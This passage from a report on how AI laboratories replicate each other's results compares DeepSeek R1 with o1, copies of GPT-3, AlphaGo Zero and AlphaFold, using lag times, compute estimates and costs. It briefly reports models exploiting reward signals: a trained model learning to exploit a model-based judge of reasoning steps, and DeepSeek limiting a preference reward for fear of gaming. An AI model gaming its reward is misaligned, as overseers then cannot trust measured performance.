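| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base, with rule-checked rewards only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
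| Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards, including one for staying in one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards plus models of human preferences | 79.8 | 92.3 |

The few thousand readable solutions came largely from R1-Zero. The researchers sampled its answers, kept the correct and legible ones, had another DeepSeek model tidy them, and had people check the result. The AIME column shows that the fine-tuning considerably reduced the model's reasoning ability, which the later stages restored. The released model still scored lower than R1-Zero on two other tests, with 71.5% against 75.8% on graduate-level science questions and 78.8% against 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Most of the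 work after R1-Zero therefore made the model pleasant and useful but added little to its reasoning.

The order of the stages mattered too. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to cover R1, DeepSeek could introduce the preference models only after the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid. DeepSeek used the reward from these models only in the last 400 steps because it feared the model being trained would game it.

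Some of DeepSeek's know-how was in the choice of individual settings. PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, needs a second large model to predict the final reward while the answer is still being written. When DeepSeek's researchers compared the two methods on a mathematics test, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most public PPO code, but came close with it at 1.0. A group that used the public code with its default setting could have concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning did not work well.

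A second setting, the clip ratio, limits how much credit an update gets for making a token more likely. With a common value, the limit applies once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. With DeepSeek's value, it applied at 11 times. The researchers found that a low limit discarded the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one risked making training unstable.

DeepSeek also had to build software for this kind of training. It generated answers on many machines, scored them, and updated the model, moving each large network out of the chips' memory when its step was done. Checking answers was slow, particularly when it meant running code, so the engineers ran the checks alongside the other work. The paper lists 18 core contributors and credits particular people with the algorithm, the clipping strategy, the rewards for mathematics, the data for each subject and the training software.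 Institutional engineering refers to this kind of division of labour, although 18 people is a small group compared with the weapons programmes in the last section.

### Methods that DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek's researchers had tried the methods that outsiders were recommending. In January 2025 they reported three problems with process rewards. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a given step was correct. When they used a model as the judge, the model in training learned to exploit it, so they would have had to keep retraining the judge at considerable expense.

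They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo. They had the model divide its answers into tagged steps, searched among possible steps using a second model that predicted success, and trained both models on the results. There were far more possible continuations than in a board game. When they limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and they could not train the predicting model well enough to guide it. They added that their failures did not prove that either approach could not work. OpenAI has never published o1's method, so o1 may have used one of them.

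Outsiders had been right about reinforcement learning, long reasoning with visible corrections, and some practical obstacles. DeepSeek, for example, faced the same shortage of test cases for code as Zhang's group. It collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests, and prompted one of its older models to write programs to generate tests. The researchers then discarded tests that correct submissions failed and kept those that caught faulty submissions.

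The guesses were wrong to include extra components. In the autumn of 2024, the ingredients of both DeepSeek's simpler method and the more complicated ones were public, but nobody could be sure from the literature which to scale up. DeepSeek found out by running large experiments, and after January 2025 any reader could learn the answer without repeating them.

### What the reviewed version added

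The January paper explained the method but gave few of the settings. *Nature* published a reviewed version on 17 September 2025, almost eight months later. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives learning rates, batch sizes, length limits and clip ratios, and the team released samples of the training data. The latest version of the preprint also gives the number of training questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 on programming contests, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 on general tasks. Groups that tried to rebuild R1 before these details were published had to choose such settings themselves.

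In the exchange with reviewers that Nature also published, DeepSeek's team said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used for pretraining contained text from those models. This affects what the lag shows, because distilling OpenAI's models would not show that DeepSeek could find a method for itself. Outsiders cannot fully check the team's statement because DeepSeek released only samples of its data. However, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which makes direct copying from it less likely, and R1-Zero's training started from a base model without any fine-tuning on examples.

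The supplement to the Nature paper lists the cost of reinforcement learning and related data generation as $294,000. This covers about 278 hours (under 12 days) of final training runs on 512 chips, but not the base model, salaries or earlier experiments.

### Why one case has two lags

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's lag at 130 days, while Cloutier and colleagues put it at 8.5 months.

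Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, used a single index designed to compare models released at different times. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. For R1 the gap was 130 days, which puts its start at 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview was released.

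Cloutier's team measured when open models caught up with the first closed model of each "era", using a different set of tests for each era. The reasoning-era tests included AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The team scaled the results on each test so that the best was 100, then averaged each model's scores. On this measure, R1 was 12.1 points behind the era's first closed model, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with R1-0528, which scored 78. Meta's Llama 2, the first open model the team tested for the previous era, had started 35.8 points behind.

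Both counts start on the same day. They differ by the 128 days between R1 and R1-0528 because R1 had caught up on one set of tests but not on the other. Raschka's figure measures how soon an open model equalled a closed model's score on a broad index. The longer figure is better evidence of how soon an open model equalled the closed one across the hard tests of that period. Both figures measure emulation, because neither shows that the follower used an equivalent method.

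The lag between the two companies depends on which events are compared. If DeepSeek's claim for R1-Lite is correct, the company matched o1-preview on mathematics in 69 days. It also claimed that R1 was on a par with the full o1, which OpenAI had released 46 days earlier. All these figures probably understate OpenAI's lead, because Epoch AI thinks it likely that OpenAI finished o1 some time before announcing it. Cloutier's team reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If the gap for o1-preview was half as long, DeepSeek would have finished R1 about 130 + 109 = 239 days after OpenAI finished o1-preview, less the time DeepSeek spent preparing its own release.

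### How much compute R1 and o1 used

Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. By these figures, DeepSeek reached a similar result with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that post-training added comparatively little, so the o1 figure is mostly an estimate of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

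R1's total is mostly pretraining as well. V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × N × D gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about four fifths of Epoch AI's estimate. The tenfold ratio therefore compares two base models and reflects little of what the laboratories spent on teaching them to reason.

The same approach gives a ceiling for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Its 10,400 steps, with 512 answers each, produced about 5.3 million answers. Generating a token takes roughly 2 × N operations and training on it another 6 × N. Even if every answer had reached the final limit of 65,536 tokens, which most were not allowed to do, the total would be:

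8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (5.3 × 10⁶) × 65,536 ≈ 10²³ FLOP

This is about 3% of the pretraining. The published costs are in line with that. DeepSeek had reported about $5.6 million for the final run of V3, about 19 times what it listed for R1.

These ratios help explain why the followers were so fast. A company that already had a strong base model could run the reasoning stage in days, and dozens of organisations owned enough chips to do so. A company without such a model faced a bill about twenty times as high and months of training. Epoch AI warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. The final figure also excludes the runs with tree search and process rewards, from which DeepSeek learned what to leave out.

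### What made the followers quick

The announcement of o1 showed rivals that the result was possible. OpenAI had also named reinforcement learning and said that more of it kept helping, so a laboratory deciding how to use its chips in September 2024 knew which direction to pursue. By the end of the year, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot had all shown reasoning models. The "four minute mile" effect, in which knowing that something is possible spurs others to do it, probably accounts for part of this rush. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues already listed six releases from industry and a larger number of projects from universities and open-source groups.

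Everybody received the signal on the same day, so it does not explain who succeeded. Qin's team started at once and had the same public information as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek also had a strong base model and a record of similar work. Its researchers had published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. Zhihong Shao, who led that paper, and Junxiao Song, whom DeepSeek credits with proposing the algorithm, were both core contributors to R1. Song also introduced the rule-checked rewards for mathematics. This closely fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity, since the people best able to use OpenAI's hint had already worked on the problem.

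The base model matters for a mathematical reason too. GRPO compares the 16 answers to a question with one another. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same accuracy reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. For a model that has a chance p of solving it on each attempt, the chance of at least one right answer is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At V3-Base's 15.6% accuracy on AIME, this comes to 93%. For a weaker model with a 1% chance, it is 15%, so about six questions in seven would be wasted. Questions vary in difficulty, so the real proportions would differ, but the contrast is large. It may also explain why university groups were so interested in step scores and search. They worked with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which seldom solve hard problems outright, and partial credit is most valuable when complete solutions are rare. A group with a weak model can choose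 easier questions, but it then trains on problems further from the frontier.

Guo and colleagues describe the key to R1 as hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough compute for reinforcement learning. They say pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning. Those three things may be enough for a company that, like DeepSeek, already has a strong pretrained model, but a newcomer would need the model too.

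It is harder to tell independent work from work prompted by the announcement. Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5 described reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning and, like DeepSeek's paper, stressed that the method needed neither tree search nor process rewards. The two companies had therefore reached much the same simple recipe in the same month, before either could have read the other's paper. Any capable laboratory may find this recipe when it experiments at sufficient scale. Both companies may also have been following OpenAI's hint, or their researchers may have talked to each other. In each case, the convergence is evidence against the idea that the method depended on some unusual insight inside OpenAI, though OpenAI may still have needed such an insight to choose the direction before anyone had shown that it would work.

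Epoch AI's essay mentions in a footnote a rumour, which its writer heard "through word of mouth", that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The writer comments that this does not sound crazy. The rumour is unconfirmed, and the footnote does not explain what counted as reimplementation. R1's final runs took less than two weeks, so the claim is physically possible for a company that already had a base model and suitable software. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic took over ten times as long to release a reasoning model as it did to get the method working, and the release dates in the table above reflect companies' plans more than their abilities. Cloutier and colleagues give some support to this reading, describing Anthropic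 as concentrating on coding in this period and not competing for the top reasoning scores.

Chips alone do not explain the order in which other laboratories followed o1. Meta had far more of them than DeepSeek and had produced the leading open model of July 2024. Yet in April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, which Cloutier and colleagues blame for ending the momentum that R1 had given to open models. Meta may have had other priorities, and one company's disappointing release is weak evidence. But it suggests that, among laboratories that could all afford the training, experience with this kind of reinforcement learning mattered more than budget.

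## Earlier replications: GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold

When OpenAI showed o1, DeepSeek already had chips, a strong base model and experience of similar work, and mainly lacked the method. In three earlier cases, outside laboratories lacked other things. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper, but few groups had the compute or skill to train so large a model. DeepMind published the method behind its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, but it needed far more compute than most groups could buy. With AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, outsiders at first had only an outline of the method.

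### Who followed GPT-3

OpenAI's paper gave GPT-3's architecture and most of its settings, but the company did not release the software it used to train the model across thousands of chips. Nvidia filled part of this gap in April 2021 by publishing a method for dividing very large models among chips and an updated version of Megatron-LM, its free training software.

Rethink Priorities found nine models similar to GPT-3 that other groups had built without trying to replicate it. The table lists three of them, plus Meta's replication and two projects by open collaborations.

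| Model | Developer | Finished, in months after GPT-3's publication | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | About 12 | Similar in size |
| PaLM | Google | About 18 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 19 | Close on tests, worse in use |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | 20 | Clearly worse |
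| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration that the company Hugging Face started | About 25 | Worse in use |

Meta finished training OPT-175B in January 2022 and published it four months later. OpenAI had waited about as long to publish the GPT-3 paper, so the two models were also finished about 23 months apart.

Google took far longer than DeepMind. A former Google engineer told Ben Cottier, who wrote the study, that Google clearly had the resources for such a model even before OpenAI built one, but that it may not have been a priority. DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. Rethink Priorities concluded that both companies already had the data, chips and engineering well within reach, but lacked the insight that scaling up language models would work so predictably.

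A lack of chips and skill held everyone else back. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's kind came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working either alone or with a university or state body. He found none that a university, a very small company or an independent group had built alone.

### What a copy cost

The study's estimates for the original and for Meta's copy show how much cheaper the second attempt was.

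| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the saving came from hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100s that OpenAI had used. The price fell further after March 2022, when DeepMind published research showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated from DeepMind's formula that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, could equal GPT-3 for about a third of the compute. His intuitive guess was that this would let about 100 more groups build such a model within two years if skill were no obstacle, and about 20 once he allowed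 for skill.

Cottier also built a simple model of how skill can replace money. It starts from the list price of the final run on rented A100s. GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would have cost about $0.82 million if the chips had worked at their theoretical top speed throughout. The budget is then:

budget = $0.82 million × K × D ÷ U

K is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run, so it rises with every failed trial. D is the fraction of the list price that the group pays, and U is its hardware utilisation. Cottier considered three kinds of group.

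| Group | K | D | U | Budget from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.30 | 50% | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with four experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 40% | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, renting chips | 5 | 0.63 | 30% | $8.6 million |

The last group needs almost nine times the first group's budget. Fewer trial runs account for a factor of 2.5, better use of the chips for 1.7, and owning chips instead of renting them for 2.1. Owning chips has more to do with wealth than with skill. Cottier included it because the most talented teams do tend to work where the data centres are, but including it makes the model overstate how much money skill alone can save. The model also leaves out time, and inexperienced teams would probably need many more hours of work. Cottier was 70% confident in the model's broad implications,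 allowing for an error of a factor of two either way.

Cottier ranked compute as the main obstacle to building such models and expertise as the second. One of his reasons was that in an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of three to 81 times. This comparison understates the importance of expertise. As Cottier acknowledged, salaries do not reflect how hard it is to find people who have trained a very large model. His central estimate is also that two thirds of a project's compute goes to trials and other work outside the final run. A group with more know-how needs fewer trials, so some of the spending on compute is due to a lack of expertise.

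The groups that overcame the compute barrier are better evidence for the ranking. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI train GPT-NeoX-20B on its chips for free, because it wanted to test its new hardware and learn what such training needs. French research agencies gave BLOOM's developers computing time worth about $3.4 million. Cottier placed such sponsorship second among the factors that sped up the followers, after publicity about GPT-3's abilities and ahead of free training software.

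### What went wrong at Meta

Meta had the GPT-3 paper, ample money and Nvidia's software when it set out to reproduce the model. It also had staff with experience of very large systems, since Susan Zhang, who co-led the project, had helped build OpenAI's reinforcement-learning system for the video game Dota 2. For *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) kept most of GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of unstable training. Meta also published its engineers' 114-page logbook to help other researchers build on the work, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

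Before the main run, a bug in the code that splits each layer of the model across several chips ruined some of the OPT engineers' early tuning experiments, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course materials that uses OPT as a teaching case. Live monitoring then revealed major problems in a first attempt at full scale. Small trials were also an imperfect guide, and @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, lists the limits of transferring their results as one topic of a talk about the project.

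The final run used 992 chips. Over two months, the engineers replaced more than 100 machines, and hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They estimate that the run restarted automatically at least 70 more times.

The training itself also became unstable. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors and should fall steadily, sometimes shot up. The engineers found that they could recover by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters. They noticed that before a failure the numbers in the model's last layer grew and an automatic scaling factor, which keeps very small values from rounding to zero, collapsed. They therefore restarted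 from points where that factor was still at least 1 and the last layer's numbers were about to shrink. Early in the run they also tightened a limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they tried a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), but progress stalled and they changed back.

A reader of OpenAI's paper could not have known these things, and Zhang and Roller's group at Meta did not fully understand them either. The group explains that papers generally omit such details, probably because testing each mid-run change separately would take much more compute. It also released its code, partly to cover details it might have left out because it hadn't noticed them. As with the length of wire in the TEA laser, the builders could get a working result without knowing which of their choices had produced it.

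According to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, the training run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. At the speed Meta reported, the computation needed only about 33 days, so training was progressing for 52% to 59% of the period, depending on how the days are counted. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Meta gave the speed as a maximum. Cottier's estimate of 78 days for the whole project includes only 33 days of training. Using the actual 63 days instead gives a total of about 108.

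Zhang and Roller's group at Meta estimated that trials, smaller comparison models and downtime roughly doubled the project's carbon footprint, which depends mostly on how long the chips run. The Rethink Priorities figures above, however, imply that the project used 3.5 times as much compute as the final run. If Meta's ratio is right, its engineers needed less trial and error than Cottier assumed, and the copy was even cheaper than estimated.

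Laboratories have since automated some of the work that Meta's engineers did by hand in 2021. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one for every 2,000 days of chip time, compared with about one for every 600 for OPT. Software handled nearly all of the Llama 3 interruptions without staff. Newer chips probably account for part of the improvement.

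Meta's team had Nvidia's code and still needed engineers on call for two months to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, GPT-3's 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor. A Brown University student who had copied GPT-2 once said that a high-school student could do the same with that code and enough money. That may have been true of GPT-2, but it does not extend to the larger model.

### How close the copies of GPT-3 came

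OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks, and its average accuracy on the 14 tests that Cottier compared was about 2% lower. On one reading test, the Meta team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even by querying GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. OpenAI must have run that test differently, so part of the gap between the two models may come from differences in testing.

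The difference was larger in use. The team reported that OPT handled direct instructions badly, often writing an imaginary dialogue that began with the instruction, and that it tended to repeat itself. Practitioners' complaints made Cottier doubt that OPT was a successful replication. One of his readers suggested that the practitioners' comparison might be unfair, because by 2022 OpenAI was offering an improved GPT-3. Cottier replied that the OPT paper had mostly compared OPT with the original GPT-3's published scores. In January 2023 he added a note to the study that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely to be significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

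Nobody has shown what OPT lacked. The training data is a plausible explanation, because OpenAI did not release GPT-3's. Meta assembled about 180 billion tokens from public collections, and left out parts of one collection because they made training less stable in small trials. Scores on standard tests could not show whether the result was as good, and a lab that aims only for such scores when reproducing a model can stop too early.

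GPT-NeoX-20B fell short of GPT-3 mainly in compute, using about a sixth as much. EleutherAI's earlier free allowance from Google had been too small for a full copy. Two people did most of the work. Their software reached 38% of the chips' top speed, not far below Meta's 47%, and they used only a third of their compute on preliminary work. Project co-leader Stella Biderman attributed this largely to experience with smaller models and said the team "probably got a bit lucky". Small groups could therefore acquire much of the skill, but GPT-NeoX does not show that they could have applied it to a model nine times the size.

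### AlphaGo Zero: the method without the chips

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in *Nature* in October 2017. The program learned Go without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The paper described the method in enough detail for others to write the program, but DeepMind released neither its code nor the trained network.

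In the method, a single network looks at a board position and gives a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which yields better move probabilities, π. It plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result, z. Training then reduces this quantity for every position:

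loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term falls as the forecast approaches the real result. The second, a sum over all legal moves, falls as the network's choices approach those of the search. DeepMind added a small penalty to keep the parameters from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

The rule is short, but applying it takes a great deal of compute. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. At 200 moves a game, that is more than 12 years of play, so around 1,500 copies must have been playing at once.

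Within weeks the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written a strong Go program, released Leela Zero, an open version of DeepMind's program. Leela Zero came without a trained network. Pascutto warned that redoing DeepMind's training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, and asked volunteers to donate computing time. They began with a small network and enlarged it as it improved.

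In May 2018, six and a half months after DeepMind's paper, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) released ELF OpenGo, which they had trained on 2,000 graphics chips. It won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals and easily beat that spring's version of Leela Zero. Both projects had the published method, working code and leaders who had built Go programs before. The most obvious difference between them is the number of chips they had.

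A later run, which Facebook's researchers fully documented, took about 16 days on the same number of chips, so training was probably a small part of the lag. Some of the remaining time must have gone to deciding to attempt the replication, debugging, and finding values that DeepMind had left out, such as the constant that controls how widely the search explores. The public record does not show how much time each took. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody can play the two systems against each other to measure how close the copy came. The Facebook team judged its network comparable to the smaller of DeepMind's two, and its wins against professionals show only that it was stronger than human players.

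Volunteers continued training Leela Zero until 2021, and from 2018 the training data included games played by Facebook's network. Leela Zero's later strength therefore came partly from computation on Facebook's chips.

Better ideas eventually removed most of the need for compute. In 2019 the programmer David Wu introduced KataGo, which kept the basic method and added several improvements. It overtook Facebook's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips, a fiftyfold reduction in compute by Wu's count. A small group with good ideas could now build a superhuman Go program on a modest budget, whereas the evidence from 2018 alone would suggest that access to chips decided who could build one.

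### AlphaFold 2: an outline of the method

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP14, a blind contest to predict unpublished protein structures, announced that AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. DeepMind described the system in general terms but did not publish its paper for another seven and a half months.

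In the meantime, according to Epoch AI, outsiders knew that AlphaFold 2 took in alignments of related sequences from many organisms, processed them with attention (the Transformer's central mechanism), and was trained as a single system, from the sequences to the final coordinates. They also knew that a module at the end built the structure in a way that did not depend on the protein's orientation. They did not know the specific architecture, loss functions or training techniques.

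David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest, used this outline to build RoseTTAFold. *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind's paper appeared. Epoch AI, reading from a published chart, puts the average scores on the CASP14 proteins at 80.3 for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2.

These are TM-scores, which measure how well a predicted structure overlaps the real one:

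TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 ÷ (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

L is the number of amino acids in the protein, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid i, and d₀ is a reference distance that increases with the protein's length. A perfect prediction scores 1, or 100 on the scale used here. For a protein of 150 amino acids, d₀ is about 4.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If every position were equally wrong, a score of 80 would mean errors of 2.3 ångströms, and a score of 90 would mean errors of 1.5. RoseTTAFold was therefore accurate enough to show a protein's overall fold and much of its detail, but it was clearly less exact than AlphaFold.

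Compute is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaFold 2, about a hundredth of GPT-3's total, and 1.4 × 10²¹ for RoseTTAFold, which trained for four weeks on 64 V100 chips. The RoseTTAFold estimate assumes 30% utilisation and implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip. Cottier's study of GPT-3 uses 125 trillion for the same chip, which would put RoseTTAFold's total at about 5.8 × 10²¹, roughly twice AlphaFold 2's. It is unclear from these estimates which project used more compute, but both amounts were within the means of a well-funded university group.

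Both teams could also train on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known protein structures. Baker's group had the skill, the chips and the data, and mainly lacked the details of the method. Working only from an outline of it, the group came close to AlphaFold's accuracy in under eight months.

Replicating AlphaFold 2 itself took longer. In July 2021 DeepMind released the model's weights, the code to run it and a very detailed description, but not the training code. A group led from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University wrote that code, trained a new model from scratch, and released it in June 2022 as OpenFold, which matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. OpenFold was a strict replication, whereas RoseTTAFold was an emulation with its own design. The work took 11 months from the full description, even though the team could compare its model with the original at every stage.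 The group was building a tool for other researchers and spent some of that time making it faster and reducing its memory use, so the 11 months don't reflect only the difficulty of replication.

### AlphaFold 3 and its open versions

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, small molecules and other partners. The paper explained the method at length, but outsiders could use the program only through a website that limited daily use and prohibited commercial work. Many scientists objected. Google DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and gave the weights to academics who applied for them.

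By then others had built their own versions. The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper. The company reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of small molecules correctly on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, with training code and a licence that allows commercial use, and claimed accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Around the same time, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, released Protenix, another reproduction with training code.

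In 2025, AlphaFold 3 outperformed all three copies on FoldBench, an independent benchmark built from structures published after the models' training data ended. The gap was modest for pairs of proteins, larger for small molecules and widest for antibodies binding to their targets, which are important in drug design. The early claims that the copies matched AlphaFold 3 rested on tests their developers had chosen. As with OPT-175B, the copies matched the original on familiar benchmarks before they matched it on harder tests.

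Early in 2026, ByteDance reported that in its own comparison a new version, Protenix-v1, outperformed AlphaFold 3 with the same training-data cutoff and model size. If that result holds up, outsiders took about four months to come close to AlphaFold 3 and nearly two years to pass it under equal conditions. They had a detailed paper throughout, so they probably spent much of the time in between working out unpublished details of training.

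### What was missing in each case

None of these cases fully isolates one input. GPT-3's followers lacked both compute and skill, and some laboratories lacked interest. The laboratories that reproduced AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 had years of experience in the same field, so those cases cannot show how long a newcomer would have taken. Protein researchers also share their data, which language-model developers seldom do.

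| | GPT-3 | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders had at first | A detailed paper | A detailed paper | An outline of the method |
| Compute for the original | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Around 1,500 copies playing for three days | About 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Main follower and lag | OPT-175B, 23 months | ELF OpenGo, 6.5 months | RoseTTAFold, 7.5 months |
| Follower's team | 11 core staff at Meta | A small research team at Facebook | A university laboratory and collaborators |
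| How close it came | Near on tests, clearly worse in use | Superhuman, with no direct comparison possible | 80 against 90 on average TM-score |
| Later result | BLOOM, with open weights but also worse in use | KataGo, stronger than ELF OpenGo for a fiftieth of the compute | OpenFold, equal to the original 11 months after the full paper |
| What the case best isolates | Compute and large-scale engineering together, with the idea public | Compute, with the idea and working code public | Details of the method, with data public and compute affordable |

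## New laboratories, hired researchers and the testimony of insiders

Nearly all the followers described so far were either established laboratories or groups short of chips, so their delays are weak evidence about the effect of people and organisation alone. A few companies could buy almost as much compute as they wanted but still had to find or build a team that could use it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began in 2023 with money but no organisation. Meta had both money and an organisation in 2025 but still fell behind, and then spent heavily to hire researchers from its rivals. DeepSeek had a large stock of chips for its size and hired mostly young people from Chinese universities.

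### How long xAI took

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 others, most of whom had worked at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. In 2024 the company built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and later roughly doubled that number. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July 2025.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Grok 4 scores 147.4 and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3. xAI therefore matched a leading laboratory's model 28 months after Musk founded the company, though OpenAI had first shown o3 in December 2024, more than six months before Grok 4's release.

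The founders were experienced, but they had left behind their old employers' code, data and test routines. They took two years, which is longer than they should have needed if know-how sat entirely in individuals, since they could then have started almost where they had left off. It is also shorter than we would expect if know-how sat entirely in organisations, since their experience should then have helped little. Part of the two years went on obtaining chips and buildings.

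A group that has already worked together may need less time. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the start of 2021, and several of them had co-written the GPT-3 paper. By December 2021 the new company had trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. That was less than a third of GPT-3's size, but few established companies had trained anything as large.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 scored slightly higher and used less than a seventh as much training compute. The table also includes an open-weight model that Alibaba released between the two.

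| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence in the compute figure | ECI | Range for the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 | 144.4 to 154.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |

If these figures are right, xAI used 7.6 times as much compute as OpenAI for a similar or slightly worse result, and about a hundred times as much as Alibaba. Epoch AI also thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. The simplest explanation is that xAI made up for a weaker training recipe by using more compute, as Cottier's model of GPT-3 replications predicts for inexperienced teams.

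The size of the difference is uncertain. If the estimate for Grok 4 is three times too high and the one for GPT-5 is two and a half times too low, the two companies used the same amount of compute. The ranges for the scores overlap, so GPT-5's lead on the index may not be real. The compute figures also leave out experiments and earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. If OpenAI distilled GPT-4.5 to help train GPT-5, some of the compute behind GPT-5 is missing from the table. The same applies to Qwen3 if Alibaba distilled other companies' models.

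xAI may also have chosen to be inefficient. A company that owns 200,000 chips and is two years behind can reasonably launch a very large run at once instead of spending six months on finding a cheaper method. The ratio of 7.6 would then reflect its hurry as well as its skill.

### Meta's hires

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a high ranking for its Maverick model on LMArena, a website where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked much lower. Meta then delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company had discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model.

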